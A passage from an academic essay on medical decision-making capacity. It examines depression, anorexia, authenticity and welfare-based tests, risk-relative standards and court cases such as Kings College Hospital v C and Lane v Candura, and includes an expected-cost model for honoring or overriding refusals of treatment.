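A narrower test might avoid this. Several writers suggest assessing whether a severely depressed patient can still imagine herself in the future. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, adapts a case from the bioethicist Jodi Halpern to show how despair can interfere with this ability. Donna is a visual artist in her fifties with diabetes. She has already lost one leg, recovered from the depression that followed, and gone back to her work and friends. She willingly goes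 into hospital to have the other leg amputated. After the operation she refuses routine antibiotics and blood thinners, and says that if she gets an infection she wants it to run its course. A psychiatric resident discovers that Donna's husband has just told her he is leaving. The resident finds that Donna has all four abilities. Donna dies of an infection soon afterwards.

Halpern's explanation is that extreme emotion can prevent evidence from changing a person's beliefs about the future until the emotion passes. Hawkins thinks the usual tests would still miss Donna, because her despair mainly affects what she wants. It would be worth asking Donna whether she would take the antibiotics if she expected to feel, a year from now, the way she felt last month. If she would, her refusal depends on a prediction she made while in despair.

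A test of whether a patient can consider a better future has to stay narrow. Healthy people are also poor at predicting their feelings, so a patient should fail only if she cannot consider such a future at all, not because she doubts it will come.

Doctors can also treat the depression and see whether the patient's wishes change. Ganzini, Lee and colleagues did this with elderly patients who had major depression, and *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences* (1994) reports on 43 of them. The researchers interviewed patients at admission to a psychiatric unit and again at discharge, asking which medical treatments they would want in their current health and in two imagined illnesses. According to a summary in The Hospitalist, most patients did not want more life-sustaining treatment after their depression lifted than they had before, and only the most severely depressed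 did.

Lee and Ganzini (1994), in *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, studied veterans over 65 who were in hospital with physical illnesses. They asked the patients, before and after treatment for depression, about their preferences for life-sustaining therapy in their current situation and in four imagined ones. The preferences of those with mild or moderate depression did not change.

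Surveys that compare patients at a single point in time have conflicting results. In a study of more than 2,500 people over 65 with chronic illnesses, also cited in The Hospitalist, those who were depressed wanted more treatment than the others. But *Older patients and intensive care*, a 2026 study of people in hospital with acute illnesses, found that more emotionally distressed patients were less willing to accept life-sustaining measures. Willingness was also lower among patients with a heavier medical burden or greater disability, which are ordinary reasons for wanting less treatment.

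This is weak evidence for a general rule that depressed patients cannot refuse. It does support offering a severely depressed patient treatment for her depression, then asking again about the life-saving treatment, if her physical illness allows the time. If she then accepts, that would not prove she lacked capacity when she refused, because she may simply have more to live for now.

### Anorexia and pathological values

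Anorexia nervosa often begins earlier than severe depression, which usually comes after a person has formed her own values. A patient with anorexia may still think clearly about everything, including the likelihood that she will starve.

Tan, Hope, Stewart and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia at length and assessed them with the MacCAT-T. The women scored about as well as healthy people on understanding and reasoning. Two clearly lacked appreciation, according to Hawkins, but the rest seemed to know that they were ill. Most intended to keep losing weight. They said that thinness mattered more to them than family, friends, education, work or even life. One said that she "didn't mind dying" and that, although she didn't really want to die, losing weight was the main thing.

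Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, and describing what might lead to a refusal is different from refusing treatment in hospital. But later research has also found that patients with severe anorexia quite often meet the usual criteria for capacity.

Tan and colleagues suggested that the women's values were "pathological". Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anorexia causes patients to value thinness above almost everything else.
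2. A Jehovah's Witness also has unusual values, but no mental disorder causes them.
3. So assessors can count the anorexic values as evidence of incapacity and still respect the religious ones.

The conclusion needs another premise to explain what is wrong with deciding by a value that an illness has caused. Grief and physical illness also change people's values, and nobody thinks those people incapable for that reason alone. If a value's origin in illness were enough to show incapacity, every patient with anorexia would lose the right to refuse, since they all have such a value, and assessors would again be applying a status test. The first premise is also weak. Psychiatrists define anorexia partly by the desire for extreme thinness, so saying that the illness causes the desire explains very little.

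Hope, Tan and colleagues later gave a better account of what might go wrong, using the example of a straight stick in water, which looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a patient may know that she is dangerously thin but feel fat so vividly that the feeling governs what she does. When a doctor asks her to justify refusing food, the only logical answer she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight, a preference she may not have held before the conversation.

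If this is right, assessors can help to create the evidence of capacity that they then record. They should therefore ask how the preference arose and whether it holds on another day, when nobody is pressing for a reason. But the account is hard to turn into a test, because a patient under the illusion may say exactly the same things as one who truly ranks thinness first.

Tsigkaropoulou, Gonidakis and Michopoulos (2026) write in *Beyond Principles* that patients often experience the beliefs that come with anorexia as part of themselves, which makes a refusal hard for clinicians to interpret. There is also a continuing debate over whether extreme denial or a distorted body image comes close to delusion. If it does, some of these patients fail the appreciation test after all, and assessors can find that they lack capacity without a test of values. *Beyond Principles* also argues that clinicians'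 own thoughts and emotions affect their ethical judgments when a patient may die, and it recommends supervision and structured reflection. The review is conceptual, so it has no figures on how often those reactions change a finding.

Some legal systems avoid the problem by not relying on capacity alone. In Scotland, doctors can intervene when a patient's ability to decide is "significantly impaired", even if she has not lost capacity entirely. This is more honest than pretending that a woman who explains her illness accurately does not understand it. But it means a patient with a mental disorder can lose a choice that someone with the same abilities and a purely physical illness would keep.

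### Whose values are they?

The psychiatrist Scott Kim proposes testing for authenticity, meaning that the values behind a decision are the patient's own. An assessor would first ask whether the patient is acting out of character and, if so, whether the change began with a mental disorder or a related event. The assessor would have reason to suspect both in a man who stopped taking his antidepressants three weeks ago and began wanting to die soon afterwards.

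*Supported Decision Making in the Prevention of Compulsory Interventions* uses a similar contrast for a different purpose. A severely depressed patient wants to leave hospital, although until recently she preferred to stay alive and well. Clinicians can use her earlier preference to start a negotiation, and she may accept treatment at home from a crisis team. This use of authenticity is safer because nobody has to declare that her present wish is not really hers.

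Using authenticity as a test of capacity protects people who have always been odd, but people who have just changed risk being wrongly found to lack capacity. A recent religious convert acts out of character, and so does a patient who has learned what she can bear after a month on a ventilator. Their new values may be entirely their own, but an assessor may struggle to distinguish those values from symptoms.

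The test also works badly for anorexia. Many patients fall ill so young that they have no earlier adult values to compare with their present ones. Some regard the illness as an essential part of who they are, so an assessor would have to overrule them about their own identity. Given these dangers, Kim does not treat inauthentic values as enough for a finding of incapacity. That protects the convert but leaves the problem unresolved for most of the patients with anorexia.

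### Hawkins's argument from welfare

Hawkins tries to solve these cases by asking why anyone assesses capacity in the first place. Her argument has three premises:

1. Society assesses capacity in order to balance free choice against people's welfare.
2. Most adults must count as capable, although all of them sometimes choose badly.
3. So the people who need protection are those who are less able than most to look after their own interests.

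She therefore defines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. Everyone would still need the four abilities. A patient who had them would lack capacity only if she met two further conditions:

- There is good evidence that she is now making a serious mistake about her own welfare.
- She has a condition that is known to make such mistakes more likely than usual.

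Hawkins measures welfare by the patient's happiness, her involvement with the people and projects that matter to her, and her suffering. Welfare in this sense depends on how the patient herself would come to see her life if she lived it, which may differ from what she wants today. Choosing death is a serious mistake if the life she gives up would hold much more good than bad in her own eyes.

Hawkins gives the example of Terence, a young man diagnosed with anorexia two years ago. He knows he may die and would rather die than gain weight. Treatment still gives him a good chance of full recovery, so by refusing it he would probably lose years that he would have valued. A patient who has had severe anorexia for a long time and has little hope of recovery may be making no clear mistake, and Hawkins would let her refuse. Hawkins would not let Donna refuse, because Donna has friends, work she enjoys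 and a record of recovering from depression.

Assessors may mistake their own idea of a good life for the patient's. Hawkins replies that patients lose the right to refuse only if they are making a serious mistake and also have a condition that makes them poor judges of their own interests. The retired school cook who gave up dialysis for her home and her dog has no such condition, so her refusal stands however foolish it looks. Hawkins would also require several specially trained assessors, who must justify their views to one another. If they cannot agree that the patient is making a serious mistake, she keeps the right to refuse.

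This reply works well for eccentric people in good mental health but less well for people with a diagnosis. Two patients might pass the same tests and make the same bad choice, and only the one with the diagnosis would lose the right to make it. Hawkins points out that the diagnosis never settles the matter alone. But it is still a fact about a group, and an individual patient with the diagnosis may judge her interests as well as anyone.

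Judging a choice by what the patient would later think also favors treatment, because many people adapt to lives they once thought unbearable, and a patient who dies cannot later say she was right. Hawkins includes the shock that can follow life-changing news among the possible conditions. In April 2001, two months after Ms B became paralyzed, her doctors might have argued that she was in shock and would come to value life on a ventilator. By the time of the ruling, she had said the same thing for about a year, which shock could hardly explain.

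Hawkins does not want anyone to adopt the proposal yet. Researchers would first have to show that people with a given condition make serious mistakes more often than others do, and they could not count every death as a mistake. For anorexia, they would need to follow patients over time and find out how good life is for those who recover.

### The woman who had lost her sparkle

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald had to decide whether C, a woman of about 50, could refuse dialysis for reasons he expected to horrify many people. Within a year, C had been treated for breast cancer and had lost a long relationship, her business and her home. On 7 September 2015 she took 60 paracetamol tablets with champagne. She survived with injuries to her liver and kidneys, and needed dialysis.

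By November she was refusing dialysis, without which she would probably die within five to ten days. Her liver consultant put her chance of recovering kidney function at 85% to 95%, but he thought recovery unlikely if it took more than three months, and two had already passed. To dialyze her by force, doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness each time.

C's daughters described a life built around looks, men, money and what C called her "sparkle". She did not want to be poor, ugly or old. Earlier that year she had refused a cancer drug because it made her fat, and apparently nobody had questioned her capacity then.

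Two psychiatrists found that C could not use or weigh the information about her prognosis. They thought she had closed her mind to the possibility of recovery and could not imagine a future that included it. Both tentatively linked this to a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist found that she had capacity, but he barely explained why in his report.

MacDonald found from the hospital notes that C's doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the two psychiatrists assumed. On 2 November, the day before one of her refusals, a doctor told her that nobody could say how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. She had also acknowledged several times that she might get better. When the Official Solicitor's representative asked whether she would still refuse if she knew she would recover, she said yes. Her choice did not depend on her pessimism about her kidneys, so that pessimism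 mattered much less.

The judge distinguished between being unable to weigh a fact and weighing it but giving it no weight. C had other reasons for refusing, including pain, exhaustion, the fear of lifelong dialysis and her original wish to die. The judge was concerned that one psychiatrist had set the standard too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". On 13 November he ruled that she had capacity. She had died by April 2016, according to the case note *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*.

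The hospital's barrister conceded that the case was close, and MacDonald accepted that the evidence allowed several reasonable interpretations. C was also, in effect, completing a suicide attempt she had made less than ten weeks earlier, and nobody could know whether her despair would have lifted.

But her case is a strong reason not to test for pathological values. One of the psychiatrists diagnosed histrionic personality disorder, partly from her life history. The other accepted that psychiatrists have no validated way to distinguish such a disorder from a very strong or difficult personality. An assessor who disliked C's values could have used the diagnosis to dismiss them as symptoms.

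The proposed tests would treat these patients differently:

| Patient | Would most people reject the choice? | Is it out of character? | Does the patient meet Hawkins's two conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who fears electroconvulsive therapy | Yes | Yes. She accepted it before. | Possibly. It helped her once, and she is severely depressed. |
| Terence | Yes | Unclear. He may have formed his values while ill. | Yes, in Hawkins's view |
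| C | Yes | No | Doubtful. Assessors might never agree that she would have valued her life. |
| Retired school cook | Opinions would differ | No | No. She has no relevant condition. |

Hawkins's conditions come closest to distinguishing Terence from C, but applying them requires predicting how each would have felt about a life that neither wanted.

### What an unwise choice can prove

An Australian judge said in 2018, as MacDonald had, that the outcome of a decision is irrelevant to capacity. Boyle disputes this, relying on earlier appeal decisions, including *Re T*, that treat a strange choice as possible evidence of incapacity. In a later case about managing money and litigation, an appeal judge applied the same principle to wise choices: sensible decisions are relevant, but they do not give capacity to someone who otherwise lacks it.

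No court has overruled these decisions. The authorities MacDonald cited establish only that a bad outcome cannot settle the question of capacity. *Re T* also contains a famous statement that patients may refuse for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Boyle points out that this freedom belongs to people who already have capacity, so the statement gives no guidance on how to determine who has it.

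Someone who accepts Boyle's reading of the cases could still want to change the law, because assessors who are allowed to give a bad outcome some weight will be tempted to give it too much. Boyle replies that banning them from considering the outcome would only encourage artificial reasoning, in which they react to the outcome but record other reasons. He would rather they admit its influence and limit it by learning about the patient's values, attitudes and relationships. Although he criticises MacDonald's statement of the law, he praises the judge for doing this with C.

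Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young go further in *Harmful choices, the case of C, and decision-making competence* (2022). In a passage Hawkins quotes, they argue that assessors should sometimes find a person incapable of making a decision "because of the harmfulness of the decision". Hawkins objects that this amounts to using her first condition without the second. Their approach sets no principled limit on whose harmful choices count, so it threatens ordinary people's freedom to make serious mistakes.

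Boyle treats harm as a clue that something may have gone wrong in how the patient decided, while Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young argue that harm can itself be a reason to find that the patient lacks capacity. The difference matters in C's case. Her likely death was a good reason to investigate how she had reached her decision, but once the investigation showed that the decision came from values she had held for most of her adult life, the prospect of her death was no further evidence that she was unable to decide.

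## Should a refusal that will cause death need more capacity than a consent?

The prospect of death can also affect a capacity finding by raising the standard the patient has to meet. Under a risk-relative standard, the ability required rises with the harm a mistaken choice would do. A patient would need little ability to choose between two similar antibiotics but a great deal to refuse dialysis. Supporters consider this common sense. Critics reply that it weakens the right to refuse in the cases where patients most need it.

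### Drane's sliding scale

The best-known version of this idea is the three-level scale that the ethicist James Drane proposed in the mid-1980s. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Situation | What the patient must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She accepts a treatment with high benefit and low risk. | She is aware of her situation and says yes. |
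| 2 | The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are real alternatives. | She understands the risks and outcomes of each option and decides on that basis. |
| 3 | Her choice is dangerous, and both doctors and the public would think it irrational. | She gives reasons showing that she has thought through the medical issues and related them to her own values. |

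At level 3, the patient's reasons don't have to be scientific or widely shared, but Drane says they cannot be "purely private or idiosyncratic".

Mrs. Pickering, the invented school cook with kidney failure, would need at most an ordinary understanding of dialysis to accept it, but to refuse it she must meet level 3. She has thought through the medical facts and related them to her wish to be at home with her dog, so she should meet that standard. But an assessor who has never cared for an animal might call her reason idiosyncratic, and Drane's wording would support that judgment.

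The scale can also raise the standard for consent. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (2026), a guide for investigators, still teaches that riskier decisions may call for a higher standard. In its example, a person may be able to consent to a single interview about a day program but not to a randomized trial. In ordinary treatment, though, doctors recommend what they think is best for the patient, so the higher standard nearly always applies to patients who refuse.

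### Buchanan and Brock's defense

Buchanan and Brock (1986) defend a similar scale in more detail in *Deciding for Others*, an article they followed with a 1989 book of the same title. They argue that a capacity assessment has to serve both the patient's self-determination and her well-being. She needs only minimal ability if other people would judge her choice substantially better for her than the alternatives, and the most ability if they would judge it substantially worse.

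The case for varying the standard is that a single threshold would be too low for some decisions and too high for others. Suppose a confused man has pneumonia. A threshold low enough for him to accept an antibiotic would also let him refuse it and die, while one high enough to protect him from that mistake would disqualify many people from simple decisions they can manage. Any threshold is a compromise between freedom and protection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that supporters of a variable standard strike a different compromise when one answer is much more dangerous than the other.

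Buchanan and Brock accept the odd result that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Their example is an otherwise healthy person offered a low-risk procedure that would save their life.

### Able to say yes but not no

Culver and Gert think this result defeats the purpose of assessing capacity, which is to let a capable patient consent or refuse. They describe a severely depressed man who has stopped eating and drinking because he wants to die. Medication has failed, and he refuses electroconvulsive therapy and intravenous fluids. He knows that he will die without food and water and that his doctors think he has a treatable illness.

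Suppose his mood lifts slightly one morning and he agrees to treatment. His doctors would go ahead, and nobody would question his competence. Just before they insert the line, his mood drops and he refuses again. He has learned no new facts, and his intellectual abilities have not changed. Culver and Gert ask what he could do to show competence while still refusing, if his doctors now call him incompetent. If he can do nothing, the doctors are really objecting to his decision.

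In another of their examples, two expert doctors disagree about how dangerous a patient's symptoms are. The patient understands their disagreement but declines more tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. Although the doctors agree about everything he has said and differ only about his disease, the one who sees little danger finds him competent on Drane's scale, and the one who fears the worst finds him incompetent.

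Culver and Gert would sometimes let doctors overrule a competent patient in such cases. The refusal would have to be seriously irrational, meaning that it leads to death or serious permanent injury and the patient has no adequate reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes a different view to them, that the irrational choice is a ground for finding the patient incompetent. Culver and Gert count a reason as adequate if any significant group of competent people would. By that standard, doctors could not overrule Mrs. Pickering's refusal, because plenty of competent people would prefer a few weeks at home to years of treatment.

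Buchanan and Brock concede that "competence" ordinarily describes a person rather than a decision. But they point out that the law already forbids overruling competent patients, and they fear an "intolerable level of abuse" if doctors could do so whenever a choice seemed irrational enough. Patients with unusual values would suffer most. Culver and Gert answer that doctors already overrule competent patients by calling them incompetent, and that admitting this openly would make the practice easier to limit.

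Culver and Gert describe the scale accurately, but their remedy is risky because it lets a doctor overrule a competent patient by showing only that the patient's reasons are inadequate. That is easier to believe about someone whose values seem strange. To find a failure of understanding, appreciation or reasoning, a doctor must at least point to something the patient said.

### How sure should the assessor be?

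Both sides are weighing two errors, and a short calculation shows what follows from the weights. An assessor is never certain that a patient has capacity, so let:

- p be the probability that the patient is capable
- D be the loss if doctors honor an incapable patient's mistaken refusal
- V be the wrong of overriding a capable patient

Honoring the refusal does harm only if the patient is incapable, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Overriding it wrongs her only if she is capable, so the expected cost is pV. Honoring has the lower expected cost when:

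(1 − p)D < pV

Adding pD to both sides gives D < p(D + V), and so:

p > D / (D + V)

Suppose Mrs. Pickering's doctors know only that she passed the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, the short assessment form. If 26% of the patients on her ward lack capacity, she has about a 93% chance of being capable.

| Loss from a mistaken refusal | Probability of capacity required | Expected cost of honoring | Expected cost of overriding | Lower-cost choice |
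|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = V | 50% | 0.07V | 0.93V | Honor |
| D = 9V | 90% | 0.63V | 0.93V | Honor |
| D = 99V | 99% | 6.93V | 0.93V | Override |

Her refusal stands until D reaches about 13 times V. At 99V, passing the evaluation once would not be enough for any patient on that ward to have a refusal honored. Even two passes would raise the probability of capacity to only about 98.5%, which is still too low, and that assumes the two results are independent. A doctor who thinks a mistaken death is 99 times as bad as a wrongful override will therefore override almost everyone, and the large majority of those patients will be capable.

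Nobody can measure D and V precisely, but they aren't arbitrary. D is the loss from a mistaken refusal, and some incapable patients refuse treatment they would have refused anyway. If half of the incapable patients like Mrs. Pickering would have turned down dialysis when they were well, the average loss is halved, so a D of 9V becomes 4.5V and the required probability falls from 90% to about 82%. An assessor who counts every death as a loss therefore requires too high a probability.

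D also depends on what the patient gives up. Mrs. Pickering is 72 and would lose perhaps a few years that she expects to dislike. A 20-year-old with pneumonia who refuses an antibiotic could lose sixty years.

V varies just as much. Forcing one injection on a patient takes a minute, whereas forcing dialysis on Mrs. Pickering would mean putting her on a machine three times a week for as long as she lived. Some of the 26 hospital psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2022) said capacity became an academic question when forced treatment, such as long-term dialysis, would be unsafe or impractical. For Mrs. Pickering, the ratio of D to V is therefore probably well below 99, and her refusal should stand.

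The same calculation explains why doctors rarely question consent. If a patient accepts dialysis by mistake, she can stop later, so the loss might be only a tenth of V, which makes the required probability about 9%. If another patient had a 60% chance of being capable, her acceptance would stand but her refusal at D = 9V would not, even though her abilities and the probability that she has capacity are the same in both cases.

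### More ability, more certainty or a harder decision

"A fatal refusal needs more capacity" can mean three different things:

- More ability: the patient must understand, appreciate or reason better than she would for a safer choice.
- More certainty: she needs the same ability as for any comparable choice, but the assessor must be surer that she has it.
- A harder decision: the facts are more complicated, so she needs more ability to cope with them.

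The calculation supports requiring the assessor to be more certain before acting when the patient might die, but it gives no reason to require more ability from the patient. "Capable" means having enough ability to make the decision, whatever the stakes.

Ian Wilks, a philosopher who defends the risk-relative standard, has questioned whether requiring more ability differs in practice from requiring more certainty. The two can look alike because an unsure assessor will ask for better answers under either rule. In a hypothetical example, ability runs from 0 to 100, patients have capacity from 50 upward, and interview scores are typically off by about 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and the assessor knows nothing else about the patient, the assessor needs a score of about 73 to be 99% sure that the patient's ability is above 50.

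The difference appears when the assessor gathers more evidence. With several careful interviews and a talk with the family, the typical error might fall to 5 points, and a score of 62 would be enough. A patient whose true ability is 65 would probably fail after one interview and pass after several. If the rule instead required an ability of 70 for fatal choices, she would fall short however much evidence the assessor gathered. An assessor who wants more certainty therefore has a duty to seek it before overriding a refusal.

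Some decisions are harder than others and need more capacity, but their difficulty has little to do with whether the patient could die. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, discusses an example from a clinical paper in which a patient with mild dementia can decide to take an antibiotic for a urinary infection but cannot weigh up complex brain surgery. She points out that the example doesn't show whether the surgery is beyond the patient because it is complicated or because it is risky. A risky decision can rest on a fact as simple as "Without the machine you will die in a few weeks", while a choice between three safe blood-pressure tablets can involve a page of side effects.

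Complexity also can't explain why a refusal should need more capacity than a consent, because a patient has to compare the same options to reach either answer. Brock argued in 1991 that the reasoning behind the two must nonetheless differ, because they lead to different choices. A patient who consents by saying "whatever you think, doctor" has skipped the comparison, and doctors accept her answer mainly because they already believe the treatment is good for her. If she lacked capacity, they would usually give her the same treatment in her best interests.

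### Omelets and tightropes

The simplest objection to the scale is that a person's abilities don't change with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school.

Supporters can accept this and still require more ability of her when failure would be worse. A school that needs 99 good omelets in 100 can reasonably turn her away. For patients, this argument does support requiring more ability, because even capable people sometimes make mistakes and better reasoners may make fewer. But it would also justify stopping capable people from choosing because they might make mistakes, which the right to decide unwisely rules out. D in the calculation above covers only the mistakes of incapable patients.

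Wilks offered a different example in 1997. A skilled tightrope walker can cross with or without a net, while a clumsy one often falls. Wilks says the clumsy walker is competent to cross with a net but not without one, though his skill is the same in both cases, so competence would depend partly on the danger.

Schöne-Seifert replies that crossing with a net and crossing without one are different tasks. The walker must not fall if there is no net, but with one he can give a mediocre performance that includes a fall, which his limited skill allows. She also agrees with earlier critics that the example is about walking, while a patient has to decide. The better comparison is with someone deciding whether to cross without a net. To decide either way, he needs to know how often he falls and what a fall would do to him, and a clumsy walker may know both perfectly well.

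Her reply defeats the idea that a patient can be able to consent to a treatment but unable to refuse it, but a scale does not have to include that idea. It could set one standard for both consent and refusal, low for nose drops and high for life-saving treatment. Several later supporters prefer this version. A patient who fell below the high standard would then lack the capacity either to accept or to refuse dialysis. This removes the contradiction but changes little in practice, because doctors would still treat the patient who had said yes. Schöne-Seifert rejects this version too and argues for a fixed threshold.

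### Paternalism under another name

The philosopher Mark Wicclair warned in 1991 that people who favor overriding risky choices could set the standard of competence for those choices too high for anyone to meet. They could still say that they never overrule a competent patient, but only because they would call a patient incompetent whenever they wanted to overrule her. Culver and Gert similarly argue that when accepting treatment is rational and refusing it is seriously irrational, no patient could count as competent before choosing, because one of her two answers would disqualify her.

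Brock replied that the charge would be fair if a patient's competence depended only on whether others thought it right to override her choice. He and Buchanan also require evidence about how she understands and reasons, so a patient who does both well enough can refuse.

That answer works only if assessors say what "well enough" means, and supporters of the scale have seldom described the higher standard in detail. As a safeguard, assessors can write down before the interview which answers would be good enough for a refusal. If they can't think of any, the interview isn't testing the patient's abilities. Drane's ban on idiosyncratic reasons would often fail this check, because it excludes some patients however well they reason.

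According to Schöne-Seifert, the low end of Drane's scale would accept a severely demented patient's consent to an antibiotic but not her refusal of it. Schöne-Seifert thinks calling such a patient competent credits her with an autonomy she doesn't have. It would be more accurate to say that she lacks capacity and that the antibiotic is good for her. Her doctors would then be responsible for the choice and would have to consider whether the antibiotic really was good for her.

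Govert den Hartogh would give up the single threshold. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence*, he argues that people who use a variable standard are weighing four things: the harm the choice would do, the choice's importance to the patient's own values, how intrusive it would be to overrule her, and her abilities. He wants them to do this openly. As with Culver and Gert's proposal, a colleague could then challenge the weights an assessor has stated. But under both proposals, a patient with excellent abilities could still lose her right to refuse if the assessor judged the harm great enough.

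### Where the debate stands

Twenty-two of 41 articles and books that had taken a side by February 2022 argued that the threshold for capacity should rise with risk, a view philosophers call "substantive". Another 12 argued only for stronger evidence of the same ability, which philosophers call the "epistemic" view, and seven supported neither. No critic objected to requiring stronger evidence, so that requirement is the closest to common ground.

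Part of the disagreement is about what "capacity" means. Nine of these works treat it only as a fact about the person's abilities, and none of them supports a threshold that rises with risk. Seventeen let circumstances such as risk count toward capacity, and 16 of them support a rising threshold. Someone who uses "capacity" to mean "the right to have this decision honored" will naturally let danger affect it. These counts can't settle which meaning is better, but patients have a practical reason to prefer the one limited to abilities. When a doctor writes "lacks capacity" in the notes, other staff will probably read it as a statement about the patient's mind.

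*Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023) is the main later reply to the critics. Kim and Berens argue that a threshold that rises with risk is coherent, avoids paternalism and best serves the aim of judging capacity correctly. They compare a fixed threshold, set at the midpoint of the range where assessors are uncertain, with one that moves down for low-risk decisions and up for high-risk ones. Because low-risk decisions are much more common, the moving threshold means that, overall, fewer people with capacity are wrongly found to lack it, but more people without capacity are wrongly found to have it.

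This is a good answer to the charge that the scale reduces people's freedom overall, but it is less help to Mrs. Pickering. Kim and Berens show that, for high-risk decisions, the moving threshold produces more false findings of incapacity than the fixed one. Other people's freedom to choose minor treatments such as nose drops doesn't make up for her losing the right to refuse dialysis. To justify the extra errors in cases like hers, a supporter of the moving threshold has to argue that D is much larger than V for those patients.

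*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2017) also defends a risk-sensitive threshold, to protect people's ability to live by their own values, but warns that whether it is acceptable depends on how assessors determine the risk. If they use the patient's values, losing a few years on dialysis may count as a small harm to Mrs. Pickering. If they use their own, the more they disagree with her, the more capacity they require. Using her values is fairer, but hard when the assessor suspects that illness has changed them.

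*Contentment is not consent* (2026), an article about the confinement of disabled people, makes the opposite legal argument. It holds that valid consent requires capacity but that respecting an objection "demands no capacity threshold at all", because consent gives someone else permission to act on the person's body or liberty, while an objection only withholds it. This explains why it is bad to force treatment even on a patient who lacks capacity, but it does not show that the objection should always be followed. A delirious man who pulls off his oxygen mask is objecting, which is a reason to be gentle and to look for another way to help him, but few people would let him suffocate.

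### What courts and clinicians do

In *Re T*, the 1992 case about a refused blood transfusion, the English Court of Appeal said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." English judges have often cited this idea. It could mean that a more serious decision requires more ability, requires more certainty that the patient has capacity, or is harder to make.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 fits it poorly. Under the Act, courts decide whether a person lacks capacity on the balance of probabilities, whatever the decision. Adults are presumed to have capacity, so a patient keeps the right to refuse unless she more likely than not lacks capacity. This is a threshold of 50%, which the calculation above gives when D equals V. A patient with an 80% chance of being capable would lose her right to refuse under the 90% rule but keep it under the Act. The Act also includes the foreseeable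 consequences of deciding "one way or another" in the relevant information, so a patient needs the same facts to accept as to refuse.

New York's highest court ruled in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986) that competent patients could refuse antipsychotic drugs. It first described competence as the ability to understand the consequences of a decision. Later it approved a list of eight factors, including freedom from any "interfering pathologic motivational pressure" and an awareness of how other people view the choice. Culver and Gert think a doctor who strongly disagreed with a refusal could nearly always find one of these factors lacking. The court did not adopt a sliding scale, but the longer list could produce a similar result.

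Clinicians often adjust the standard for capacity to the risk. Kane and colleagues cite a video experiment by Kim, Caine and colleagues (2006), which found that clinicians endorsed risk-sensitive assessment but differed considerably in their assessments. They also cite a 2015 survey by Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno, in which physicians' general views about the standard did not always match their views on particular cases, and their personal values influenced how they used it. Two patients with the same abilities and illness could therefore face different standards, depending on who assessed them.

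Kane and colleagues interviewed 26 psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand, who described 73 cases they had found hard to judge. Several said they set a higher standard for capacity as the danger rose, and one of them called this a sliding scale. Others said they kept the same standard but looked for more evidence. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then judged her risk of choking to be lower than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The psychiatrist thought the lower risk had mattered, although staff had also become more flexible about her meals by then.

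Some of the psychiatrists worried that if riskier choices required more capacity, a patient with some cognitive impairment who made such a choice would end up having to prove her capacity, when the law requires the assessor to prove that she lacks it. They broadly agreed that when the danger is greater, assessors should be more thorough and do more to help the patient decide.

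## Do clinicians judge capacity by whether the patient agrees with them?

When Rosaria Candura agreed to have her gangrenous leg amputated in April 1978, nobody questioned her competence. She withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation. By 11 May her daughter had asked a Massachusetts court for authority to consent on her behalf.

Candura was a 77-year-old widow with diabetes. Surgeons had removed one of her toes in 1974 and part of her right foot in November 1977, but the gangrene had come back. She said she had been unhappy since her husband's death, did not want to burden her children or live in a nursing home, and did not believe the operation would cure her. Her thoughts sometimes wandered, and she had a distorted sense of time. She agreed to the operation again around 9 May and on 20 May, but soon changed her mind both times.

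Two psychiatrists testified. Dr Kelley thought the patient could not make a rational choice. He inferred from her unwillingness to discuss the operation with him that she could not face the problem. He also regarded refusing life-saving treatment as suicidal and thought toxins from the gangrene might be affecting her mind. Dr Zeckel, who had got her to explain her reasons, thought she was competent. Both psychiatrists saw their disagreement as philosophical. Zeckel called it "a personal philosophy type of thing" and described Kelley as more protective, while Kelley said, "I spend all my life trying to keep people alive."

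In *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed a trial judge's decision to let Candura's daughter consent to amputation on her behalf. The court noted that until Candura withdrew her own consent, "her competence was not questioned". It held that a medically irrational choice does not by itself make a patient legally incompetent, because the law protects even unwise decisions. There was no evidence that Candura's confusion kept her from understanding that she was choosing death. Mary Northern, by contrast, wanted both to live and to keep her feet.

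The hospital was still willing to operate if Candura consented again, and the court thought this was right. If she was competent to refuse the operation, she was also competent to accept it. But anyone who agreed with Kelley that she was incompetent could not have relied on her consent either.

A hospital that accepts any yes but questions every refusal can also get consent from a wavering patient by asking repeatedly. Suppose she has a one in five chance of agreeing each time, and her answers are independent. After ten requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 89%.

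It can be reasonable to question a patient's capacity because she refuses treatment, but a clinician who finds that she lacks capacity for that reason, whatever abilities she has shown, is judging her by whether she agrees. Candura's case involved some of both, and each requires different evidence to establish.

### Who gets assessed

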